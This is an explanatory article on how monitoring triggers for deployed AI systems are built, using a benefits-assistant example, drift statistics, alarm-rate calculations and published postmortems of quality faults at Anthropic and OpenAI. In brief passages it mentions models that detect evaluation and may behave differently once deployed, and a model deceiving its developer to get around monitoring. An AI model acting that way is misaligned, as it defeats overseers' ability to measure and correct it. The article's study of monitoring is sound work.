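# How monitoring triggers for deployed AI systems are designed and gamed

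## What a monitoring trigger consists of

A monitoring trigger is a rule that turns measurements of a running AI system into a warning or a duty to act. "If more than 4% of the checked answers are wrong on three days in a row, withdraw the latest update" is one such rule. Organisations need triggers because tests before release take place under controlled conditions that differ from real use. An AI system may also behave differently when given the same input twice, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Even a thorough test therefore samples only part of what the system will do.

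Engineers have long monitored ordinary software for crashes, slow responses and error messages. An AI system can pass all of those checks while the quality of its answers falls. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes such silent failures, in which the system stays available, returns technically valid output and raises no software error. A trigger for an AI system therefore has to be based on a judgement of the output or on a proxy for that judgement.

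Suppose a government agency (the deployer) runs an assistant that answers claimants' questions about public benefits, such as who qualifies for housing support and which form to send. A company (the developer) built the assistant and ships updates to it. Each day, agency staff check a random sample of 500 answers against the benefit rules. At launch, they found that 2% of the sample was wrong, or about ten answers a day.

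Suppose the agency adopts the rule above and the developer ships an update on a Monday night. On Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday the reviewers find 23, 26 and 24 wrong answers (4.6%, 5.2% and 4.8%). All three counts are above the limit of 20, so on Thursday evening the agency has to go back to the previous version. If the reviewers had found 19 wrong answers on Wednesday, the three-day count would have gone back to zero.

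### The six parts

| Part | In the benefits assistant | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Share of wrong answers among the 500 that reviewers check each day | People argue from complaints and anecdotes |
| Baseline | 2%, the share at launch | Nobody can tell whether 4% is a decline or the usual level |
| Threshold | 4%, or 20 answers | Each bad day starts a debate about whether it is bad enough |
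| Window | Three days in a row | One unlucky day counts as much as a lasting decline |
| Required action | Withdraw the latest update | The alarm goes off and the assistant runs on unchanged |
| Responsible person | The agency's service manager | Everyone who sees the alarm can leave it to somebody else |

The baseline and the threshold are easy to confuse because the written rule mentions only the 4% threshold. Naveed and colleagues distinguish them because the same reading can support different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. For the benefits assistant, 4% is double the launch rate, but it would be an improvement for an assistant that launched at 6%. Baselines also become outdated. Once the legislature has rewritten the benefit rules, the questions may be harder than they were at launch, and 2% may no longer be a fair standard.

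Real monitoring arrangements often lack one of the six. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks. One of those documents lists unexpected patterns of use after deployment as a key risk to track, but gives no threshold at which the company must act. It scored 10% for monitoring changes in outside risk and 0% for quantifying its risk thresholds. Participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring had the same complaint about their own field, asking whether anyone had established performance baselines and calling for "deviation thresholds" on top of them that would trigger a review or a correction.

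The components in the last two rows of the table cause at least as much trouble. One workshop participant found it unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly, and another asked who could act on a finding. The standard remedy in software operations is a runbook, a guide written before anything goes wrong. *AI Application Operations* (2026) applies this to AI, with a runbook that lists the owner, the steps for assessing the problem and the fallback or rollback to use when monitoring shows a degradation. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides interview questions for an organisation's leaders, including who is monitoring the system, what would cause the organisation to shut it down, and which risk thresholds are in place. A leader who can answer all of these already has most of a trigger, even if nobody has written it down.

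Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes to prevent omissions by writing the rule as a file that software can check. The file accompanies an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) and sets out what the agent may do. The checking program rejects a file that has no named owner, or whose monitoring section lacks logged events, detectors or a review schedule. It also requires at least one performance figure with a level that counts as automatic failure. The format has no separate section for a baseline. A completeness check catches an empty field but still accepts a threshold set too high ever to be crossed.

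### What a trigger is not

A pre-release evaluation produces a verdict on one version of a system and often supplies the baseline for the trigger used after release. However, it may make the system look better than it is. Rao and colleagues cite research in which some models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

Filters work on single outputs. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe how AI providers layer them: fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers take a second look at whatever the fast ones flagged, and other monitors go through the stored logs at intervals. A filter could stop the benefits assistant from revealing a claimant's identity number. It would be of little use against an error rate that has doubled, because each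 wrong answer about a deadline looks harmless on its own. A trigger works on counts over many answers. (The two can be joined: the number of answers that a filter blocks each day is a perfectly good measure for a trigger.)

An incident report concerns an event, and under most legal definitions the harm has already happened. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health and infringement of fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Act allows 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also covers some events that occur before any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a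 way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Events set off these legal reporting duties, while measurements set off monitoring triggers. If a family loses its housing support after a wrong answer, that may be a reportable incident even in a week when the error rate is 1%, whereas three days at 5% trigger the agency's rule even if no claimant has yet been harmed.

Organisations need both automated monitors and reports from people, because the monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

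AI companies also use the word "threshold" in another sense in their safety policies. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, and determines whether the company releases the model and with what safeguards. Monitoring triggers apply instead to what a system does after deployment.

### Who sets the rule, who measures and who pays

In the example, the agency could write the rule into its contract with the developer. The developer could offer its own rule as part of the product, or a regulator could impose one on every benefits service. The agency's reviewers, the developer, or an auditor could do the measuring. An auditor here is a regulator or an independent firm that checks the reported figures.

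These parties see different things. Rao and colleagues quote the observation that developers do not know how others are using their model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Sidhu and colleagues make the wider point that signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, developers and application makers, so that no single organisation sees them all.

Alarms and missed alarms also affect them differently. After an alarm, the developer loses an update it paid to build, and perhaps some standing with its customer. The agency has to manage the return to an older version, and it pays for the reviewers every day whether or not there is an alarm. A missed alarm mostly harms claimants, who keep receiving wrong answers and had no part in writing the rule. The arrangement is awkward when whoever takes the measurements also stands to lose from an alarm. This is common, since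 organisations often do their compliance monitoring in-house, and a NIST workshop participant asked how anyone could trust such monitoring.

Responsibility tends to be unclear even where nobody has a motive to ignore problems. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 30 report organisational and skill gaps, a category that includes unclear responsibilities and ownership split between teams. The only more common difficulty was tracing a fault to the component that caused it (31 sources).

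### How a trigger can mislead

A **false alarm** occurs when a trigger fires even though the system has not deteriorated. The reviewers may have drawn an unlucky sample, or a new reviewer may mark more strictly than the old one. **Detection delay** is the time between when the system starts to deteriorate and the alarm. Under the agency's rule, this delay can hardly be shorter than three days, however bad the update is.

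A shorter window or a lower threshold reduces the delay in detection but causes more false alarms. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends choosing among statistical tests based on how much harm false alarms and late detection would each do. False alarms waste engineers' time, and Naveed and colleagues report that badly set thresholds also desensitize engineers to alerts, so they ignore real ones.

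A **proxy measure** is a quantity that people watch because the one that matters is late, costly or impossible to observe. Checking an answer about benefits takes a person who knows the rules, so it would be cheaper to count how many users ask the same question twice, or to have a second language model grade the answers. Naveed and colleagues say that most monitoring depends on proxies, and they caution against reading too much into them. A change in what users ask does not show that the answers have become worse, nor does the absence of change show that they are right. Many of their sources track shifts in a system's inputs or outputs, but only two track whether the relation between inputs and correct outcomes has changed.

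**Gaming** means changing what a trigger records without making the improvement the record appears to show. If the developer retrained the benefits assistant to answer every hard question with "please contact your local office", reviewers would count fewer wrong answers, but claimants would get less help.

**Goodhart's law** is the more general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once rewards or penalties depend on it. Even a team working honestly to reduce the count of wrong answers may drift towards whatever the reviewers don't check. Participants in NIST's workshops named the law as a major obstacle to monitoring, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get.

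### How much anyone knows about practice

Rao and colleagues published NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. They drew on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 people. Participants described a lack of standards for judging monitoring after deployment, and some did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools on sale. Competitive pressure was another barrier, because it gives developers reasons to "move fast and break things", even in fields where mistakes are grave. Vendors also see little point in building monitoring that customers will not pay for.

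All this comes from what anonymous speakers said in sessions that NIST's staff took notes on but did not record. The report is good evidence of what practitioners believed they lacked in the spring of 2025, but it gives no figures on how often triggers fire, how often they are right, or what organisations do in response.

Naveed and colleagues come closer to that question, and find little to answer it with. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, and kept 37 academic sources and 57 others, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 94, 78 present an approach or a tool:

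| Evidence offered | Sources |
| --- | --- |
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

The first figure partly reflects where Naveed and colleagues looked, because product pages seldom report trials and 42 of the 45 come from outside the academic literature. But product pages are also the main source of information on systems like the benefits assistant, since 33 of the 50 sources that cover generative AI are tool websites. The evaluations mostly report detection accuracy, speed and measures of data quality. They seldom report what happened to the people or the organisation relying on the system. Naveed and colleagues also sort the reported difficulties of monitoring into 19 kinds, from alert fatigue to privacy, but do not include manipulation of the measure by the party being monitored.

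## Telling deterioration from drift

Drift is any change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. Deterioration is a change that makes the system worse at its job or more harmful. Drift is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a service manager deciding whether to withdraw an update needs to know about deterioration. Rao and colleagues list drift detection as an open challenge in checking that a deployed system still works as intended.

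### Four kinds of change

Write x for a claimant's question and P(x) for how often claimants ask it. The benefits assistant's error rate is then a sum over all questions:

error rate = Σ P(x) × P(wrong answer | x)

The second factor is the chance that the assistant's answer to question x is wrong. It depends on the assistant, on the benefit rules and, when the question leaves out important facts, on who is asking. Together with the first factor, that makes four things that can change the error rate.

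A **change in inputs** alters only P(x), the distribution of questions the assistant receives. For example, a factory closes and three times as many people ask about unemployment benefit, while the rules and the assistant stay the same.

**Change in the frequency of outcomes.** Many people ask "Can I get housing support?" without giving their income. At launch, 30% of them qualified, and the assistant usually replied "probably not". After a recession, 55% qualify. The question and the rules are the same, but the reply that was right for 70% of these people is now right for 45%.

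In **concept drift**, the correct answer to the same question changes. For example, the legislature raises the savings limit for housing support from €16,000 to €20,000 on 1 April, but the assistant still tells a claimant with €18,000 that they are over the limit, as it correctly did in March.

**Change in the model.** The developer ships an update, after which the assistant confuses two forms that it used to keep apart.

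The distinction affects whether the required action will work. In the example, the agency's rule is to withdraw the latest update, which helps if the update caused the errors. It would not help after the change in the law, because the previous version also has the old savings limit.

### Drift without harm, harm without drift

A common measure of change in inputs is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of cases in each category at two points in time:

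PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so every category adds zero or a positive amount. Suppose the agency sorts questions by topic and compares the launch month with the month after the factory closed.

| Topic | Launch | Now | Difference | ln(now ÷ launch) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing | 40% | 30% | −0.10 | −0.288 | 0.029 |
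| Child benefit | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| Disability | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unemployment | 10% | 30% | +0.20 | 1.099 | 0.220 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.289 |

Analysts customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as worth a look, and anything above 0.25 as a major shift. This custom comes from credit scoring, where lenders compare today's applicants with the people whose records they used to build a scorecard. The cut-offs are rules of thumb that weren't derived from lenders' losses, and they ignore sample size. With four topics and only 50 questions in each month, chance alone would produce an average PSI of roughly 0.12.

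The agency's PSI of 0.289 indicates a major shift in the questions asked, but that shift could have almost any effect on claimants. If the assistant gets 2% of answers wrong on every topic, the overall error rate stays at 2%. If unemployment questions are a little easier than the rest (1.1% wrong against 2.1%), the rate falls from 2% to 1.8%. If they are much harder (11% wrong against 1%), it doubles to 4%. The PSI is the same in all three cases because its formula does not include error rates. If claimants keep asking the same questions after the change to the savings limit, the PSI will be zero even though people with €18,000 in savings are getting wrong answers.

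Harm can also occur without drift. If the assistant has misstated the rules for refugees since its first day, those errors are already part of the 2% baseline, and a trigger that responds to change will never detect them. An average can hide deterioration, too. Naveed and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose measured accuracy holds steady while outcomes for a protected group get worse.

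### Substitutes for the correct answer

Many deployers cannot afford daily checks by staff, and waiting for events to show which answers were right may not help. The housing office decides a claim weeks after the conversation, and a claimant who is wrongly told that she does not qualify may never apply, so no decision will reveal the error. Deployers therefore use proxies such as the PSI on the questions, which is available immediately but measures only the questions.

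A monitor can also track **output distributions**, such as how long the answers are, how many are refusals, and how many tell people that they qualify. Unlike input counts, these counts respond to a change in the model, but they need a reference for ordinary variation. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 27% of its opinions differed between the versions. Two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions for one version and 7.0% for the other, so most of the 27% was a real change. The count can't show whether the change was for the worse. On a medical licensing exam, which has correct answers, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers differed between two versions, but accuracy fell only about four points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, because the newer version corrected some old mistakes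 while making new ones.

**User complaints** have an advantage over any word count because they come from people who have seen the answers, but people's standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". All the votes were on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Voters' preferences between the two models showed no trend in 2024.

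The battle log contains no text, so the study could control for the difficulty of the questions only through labels such as language, topic and length. Even so, the rise appears on easy English prompts and in each of the seven most common languages, and rising standards look like the best explanation. The agency could therefore see complaints climb year after year even if its assistant stayed the same. With benefits, complaints are just as likely to miss a real decline, because a claimant who doesn't know that an answer is wrong has no reason to complain.

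**Scores from another model** cost little and can cover every answer. Their weakness is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a grading model catches 80% of the wrong answers and also flags 3% of the right ones. When 2% of the answers are wrong, it flags 4.5% of them all (80% of 2%, plus 3% of 98%). When 4% are wrong, it flags 6.1%. The true error rate has doubled and the score has risen by a third. If staff check a sample of the grader's verdicts, they can work out its two error rates and correct for them:

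true error rate = (flagged share − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03)

The correction is valid only while the grader's error rates stay constant. A grader that still uses the old savings limit will pass answers that the change in the law made wrong, and an update to the grader will shift the scores of an unchanged assistant.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

A study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew public attention to drift in language models. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer on that task shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. On programming exercises, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted dropped from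 52% to 10%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that readers were mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the correct answer. They added 500 non-primes and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". On this view, neither version could do the task, and the test had rewarded the March version's habit of guessing "prime". In the coding test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as submitted, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

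The revised study addresses both points. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's share of working programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The test set now has 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and the June version called 98.7% of them non-prime, so it scored about half. The March version still scored 84% on the mixed set, which seems to contradict the claim that it was just guessing "prime". The choice of non-primes probably explains much of this discrepancy. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about four in five non-primes are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

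So the fall on the programming task was a change in format, and the fall on primes was at least partly a change in how the model tended to answer. Such changes still matter to a deployer. If the agency's software expects a bare form number and the assistant starts to wrap it in a sentence, claimants get an error message. Unlike a loss of ability, this can be fixed with a few lines of code. A change in format can also make a model look better. GPT-4's score on questions that required several searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had often failed to use the layout that the surrounding software could read.

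The study compared two dates and two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT daily and monthly on questions from 21 benchmarks and, according to Chen, Zaharia and Zou, found mostly small shifts, under 5%.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A customer who buys access to a named model usually can't tell whether the provider has changed it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the possible changes: further training, compression that uses less precise numbers (quantization), replacement with a smaller model that imitates the original (distillation), or new standing instructions (the system prompt). The provider may have good reasons for any of these.

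*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to detect changes in a model served through an API. Once an hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in return. These endpoints also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its likeliest next tokens. These values vary between identical requests because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the arithmetic. To account for this, the researchers averaged each token's log probability over 24 replies, did the same for the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference across tokens. They reported a change when that difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above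 its recent average.

In tests on 290 altered copies of five small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. It costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a benchmark. On the live endpoints, it found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, 34 of them in open-weight models, but none has been confirmed. Of the providers the researchers asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

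The method is extremely sensitive to drift but doesn't show whether the system has deteriorated. One of the 37 changes was probably superficial, altering how the endpoint turned tokens into text but not the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues propose using such alarms to start a closer investigation, which seems right. For the agency, such an alarm would be a reason to check 2,000 answers the next day instead of 500.

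### Three faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of deterioration that a developer's own monitoring missed. The company serves its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Three faults overlapped:

| Fault | Began | Remedy | Known extent |
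| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing: some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output: stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 25 August | Rolled back 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published |
| Token selection: the likeliest next token sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for others; no share published |

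The routing fault grew on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to load balancing that sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour came on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Some had many, because a conversation sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and was below 0.0004% on Google's.

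The token-selection fault began when engineers tried to fix an earlier bug. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, then samples from the most likely ones. Parts of that calculation ran at different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most likely, so that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround for one form of the problem in December 2024. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut gave wrong results only for some batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

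Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. In its first public notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the company described 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 and blamed a rollout of the software that runs the model. On 12 September it announced on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes of all the reported problems, and it published the postmortem on 17 September. Anthropic first deployed a fix for the routing fault thirty days after the fault began.

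Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial groups for new releases, but it gives several reasons why these were not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores the final result may not show the mistake. The evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Symptoms differed between platforms, and nobody connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with a routine load-balancing change made the same day.

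The fault was also hard to detect from an average score, because a fault in 0.8% of requests can lower the average by at most 0.8 points. In the benefits assistant, such a fault would spoil about four of the 500 answers that reviewers check each day, raising the number of bad answers from 10 to 14, still below the limit of 20. The decline was much larger for people on the wrong servers than the average suggested. A trigger that computed the error rate separately for each group of servers would have been more likely to detect the fault.

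Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, continuous evaluation on the systems that serve users, and better tools for tracing complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It published no thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new evaluations would have caught a fault at 0.8%. They also have only the company's word that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

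### Later postmortems

OpenAI looked into similar complaints about Codex, its programming assistant, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team had seen no sign of a problem in its main product metrics or in its own use. It found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the explanation was that inputs had changed. Users were connecting more external tools, and more of their sessions ran so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which lowers accuracy when it happens repeatedly. The team also found a harmless change that had added two extra blank-line characters to the text sent to the model.

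Claude Code deteriorated again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, again identifies three causes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten long waits, then reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was also cleared at every later turn, which made the model forgetful until the company fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code, and withdrew it four days later.

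Anthropic missed or misjudged each problem for a different reason. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, which managers wrongly accepted in exchange for speed. The idle-session bug got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions. Several weeks of testing showed no decline from the instruction to be brief, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic now promises to run that broader set for every change to the instructions, release changes gradually and have more staff use the same version as customers.

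All three faults were in the product built on top of the API, not in the API that other companies pay to use. A test that queries the API, like the one by Chauvin and colleagues, would therefore have found nothing. The product's own records did show signs of trouble. InfoQ (2026) reports that an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing straight away. These symptoms closely match the company's account, although the account does not confirm all her claims.

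All three investigations began with complaints, which is some reason to keep complaints as a trigger despite the Chatbot Arena findings. But these cases are weak evidence of how often complaints are right, since companies rarely write postmortems about complaints that uncovered no problem.

### The moving baseline

Every comparison in this section needs a baseline, but a figure fixed at launch goes out of date as laws, claimants and users' standards change. If "both are bad" votes followed the Arena trend, a rule that compared them with the launch month would show a rise of about 20 points in a year for an unchanged model.

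A frozen copy gives a fairer comparison. The agency keeps the launch version running in the background, puts a sample of current questions to both versions, and has the same reviewers mark the answers without knowing which is which. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did something similar with their votes. They used other unchanged models to estimate each month's harshness, and when they subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. However, the subtraction removes everything that both versions share. If both give the same wrong answer after the savings limit changes, the difference between them is zero even though claimants are worse off. The agency would therefore have to track both the difference and the plain error rate. It also needs the developer to keep the old version available, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI maintained its dated versions for only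 a few months.

The simplest way to stay current is to compare each month with the one before. Chauvin and colleagues use a moving comparison with adjacent 24-hour windows, which suits their purpose because swapping one model for another produces a sudden jump. (They mention the CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations over time, as an alternative.) A moving comparison is a poor choice for detecting slow decline. Suppose the assistant's error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.3 points a month, and an alert fires when a month is more than one point worse than the last. After a year 5.6% of the answers are wrong, nearly three times the launch rate, and the alert has never fired. The error rate would have crossed a fixed limit of 4% in the seventh month.

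## Setting the threshold

The agency's rule fires after three consecutive days with more than 20 wrong answers each. How good the rule is depends on how often it would fire while the assistant is working normally and how long it would take to fire after the assistant got worse. Anyone can calculate both for a daily count out of 500.

### What a limit of 20 does

It is easiest to start with a one-day rule, under which the alarm goes off on any day when reviewers find 20 or more wrong answers. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the count follows the binomial distribution:

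P(alarm on one day) = Σ C(500, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(500 − k), summed from k = 20 to k = 500

Here C(500, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of 500. At the launch rate of 2%, the sum is 0.0031, and the average wait for an alarm is one divided by that, or 320 days. A healthy assistant therefore sets off a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate rises to 4%, the daily chance is 0.53 and the alarm comes after 1.9 days on average. A rise to 3% gives a daily chance of 0.12 and takes 8.2 days. Moving the limit by one or two errors changes these figures a good deal:

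| Alarm at | Days between false alarms (2%) | Days to catch 4% | Days to catch 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 errors | 75 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 151 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 320 | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| 21 | 710 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| 22 | 1,650 | 2.8 | 19.8 |

Allowing one more error roughly doubles the time between false alarms and increases the time needed to notice a rise to 3% by about half. A doubled error rate is easy to catch at any of these limits.

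The agency's actual rule is far more lenient than its wording suggests. A healthy assistant would produce three days in a row above 20 about once in a million years. But the rule would take 19 days on average to catch a rise in the error rate to 4%, and nearly six years to catch a rise to 3%. It caught the faulty update in the example in three days because the error rate had risen to almost 5%.

A traditional control chart would also set the limit at 20. Walter Shewhart devised these charts for factories in the 1920s, and they usually place the limit three standard deviations from the normal level. For the benefits assistant, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 3.13 errors, so the limit is 10 + 3 × 3.13 = 19.4, and 20 is the first count above it. If the daily counts followed a bell curve, a healthy process would cross that limit once in 741 days. The exact figure is once in 320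 days, because counts of rare errors have a longer upper tail than the bell curve.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. If two claimants in the sample ask the same question and the assistant gets one wrong, it will probably get the other wrong too. In the extreme case where every mistake appears twice, the average is still ten errors a day, but false alarms come every 33 days. The calculation also assumes that 2% is the true launch rate. If the agency measured that rate on a single day's sample, the true figure could easily be 2.5%, and an unchanged assistant would set off a false alarm every 35 days.

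### Watching forty series

The routing fault at Anthropic was a reason to calculate error rates separately for each group of servers. The same reasoning applies to topics and languages, but every extra series adds false alarms. Suppose the agency checked 500 answers a day in each of the 40 combinations of ten benefit areas and four languages. With a limit of 20 in every series, it should expect 40 × 0.0031 ≈ 0.12 false alarms a day, or about one every eight days.

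The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm probability by the number of tests. Returning to one false alarm in 320 days over the whole set means cutting the probability for each series to a fortieth of the original. A limit of 24 errors comes close, with one false alarm in 253 days, and a limit of 25 exceeds the target, with one in 667. But with a limit of 25, a rise in one language's error rate to 4% takes 6.6 days to catch instead of 1.9, and a rise to 3% takes 99 days instead of eight.

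Adding a second check is more efficient. Suppose the limit stays at 20, but whenever a series reaches it, reviewers check another 500 answers the same day and raise the alarm only if they find at least 18 errors. False alarms then come every 597 days. The rise to 4% takes 2.7 days to catch, and the rise to 3% takes 33 days. While the assistant is healthy, reviewers have to check one extra batch about every eight days.

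### Adding up small excesses

A daily limit throws away yesterday's evidence. Four days with 16 errors each are suspicious when the usual number is ten, but none of them reaches 20. The cumulative sum rule (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + errors today − k)

The alarm goes off when S reaches a limit h. The allowance k lies between the normal count and the count worth catching, here between 10 and 15, and the example uses 13. A normal day pulls the total down and a bad day pushes it up. The floor at zero prevents a long healthy spell from building up credit that would hide a later decline. With h = 9, a week could look like this:

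| Day | Errors | Errors − 13 | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 9 | −4 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 15 | +2 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 12 | −1 | 1 |
| Thursday | 17 | +4 | 5 |
| Friday | 18 | +5 | 10 (alarm) |

A fair comparison requires the two rules to have the same false-alarm rate. Because the counts are whole numbers, no value of h gives exactly 320 days between false alarms for this k, but h = 9 gives about 420, which is slightly better. Even with fewer false alarms, the CUSUM catches a rise to 3% in 4.9 days on average, while the daily limit takes 8.2. Both take 1.9 days to catch a rise to 4%. The CUSUM is therefore better for catching small, lasting rises. Its alarms can be harder to explain to a developer, though, who will point out that 18 errors on Friday is below 20.

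### Why repeated significance tests go wrong

Many teams would use an ordinary significance test instead. At the 5% level, such a test wrongly reports a decline in a healthy system one time in 20, provided the team runs it only once. If the team runs it on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Pooling all the data since launch doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled average will eventually move past any fixed number of standard errors, triggering the test even if the system never changed. A control chart will eventually give a false alarm too, but whoever sets it up knows how often to expect one.

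In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated the effect of checking a bound repeatedly as data arrives. They drew sequences of up to 1,000 yes-or-no observations with a true average of 0.6 and used a standard formula to compute a lower bound on that average, which should be too high at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they checked it repeatedly, the share of sequences with at least one error soon passed 10%.

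They also tried two Bonferroni corrections that spread the 10% over an endless series of checks. The first halves the allowance at each check, so the tenth check gets 0.01%. The second shrinks it with the square of the number of checks, so the tenth gets about 0.06%. With halving, the bound did not tighten as more data arrived. The second correction did better, but its bound was still looser than one designed for continuous checking, because Bonferroni doesn't account for how much consecutive checks have in common.

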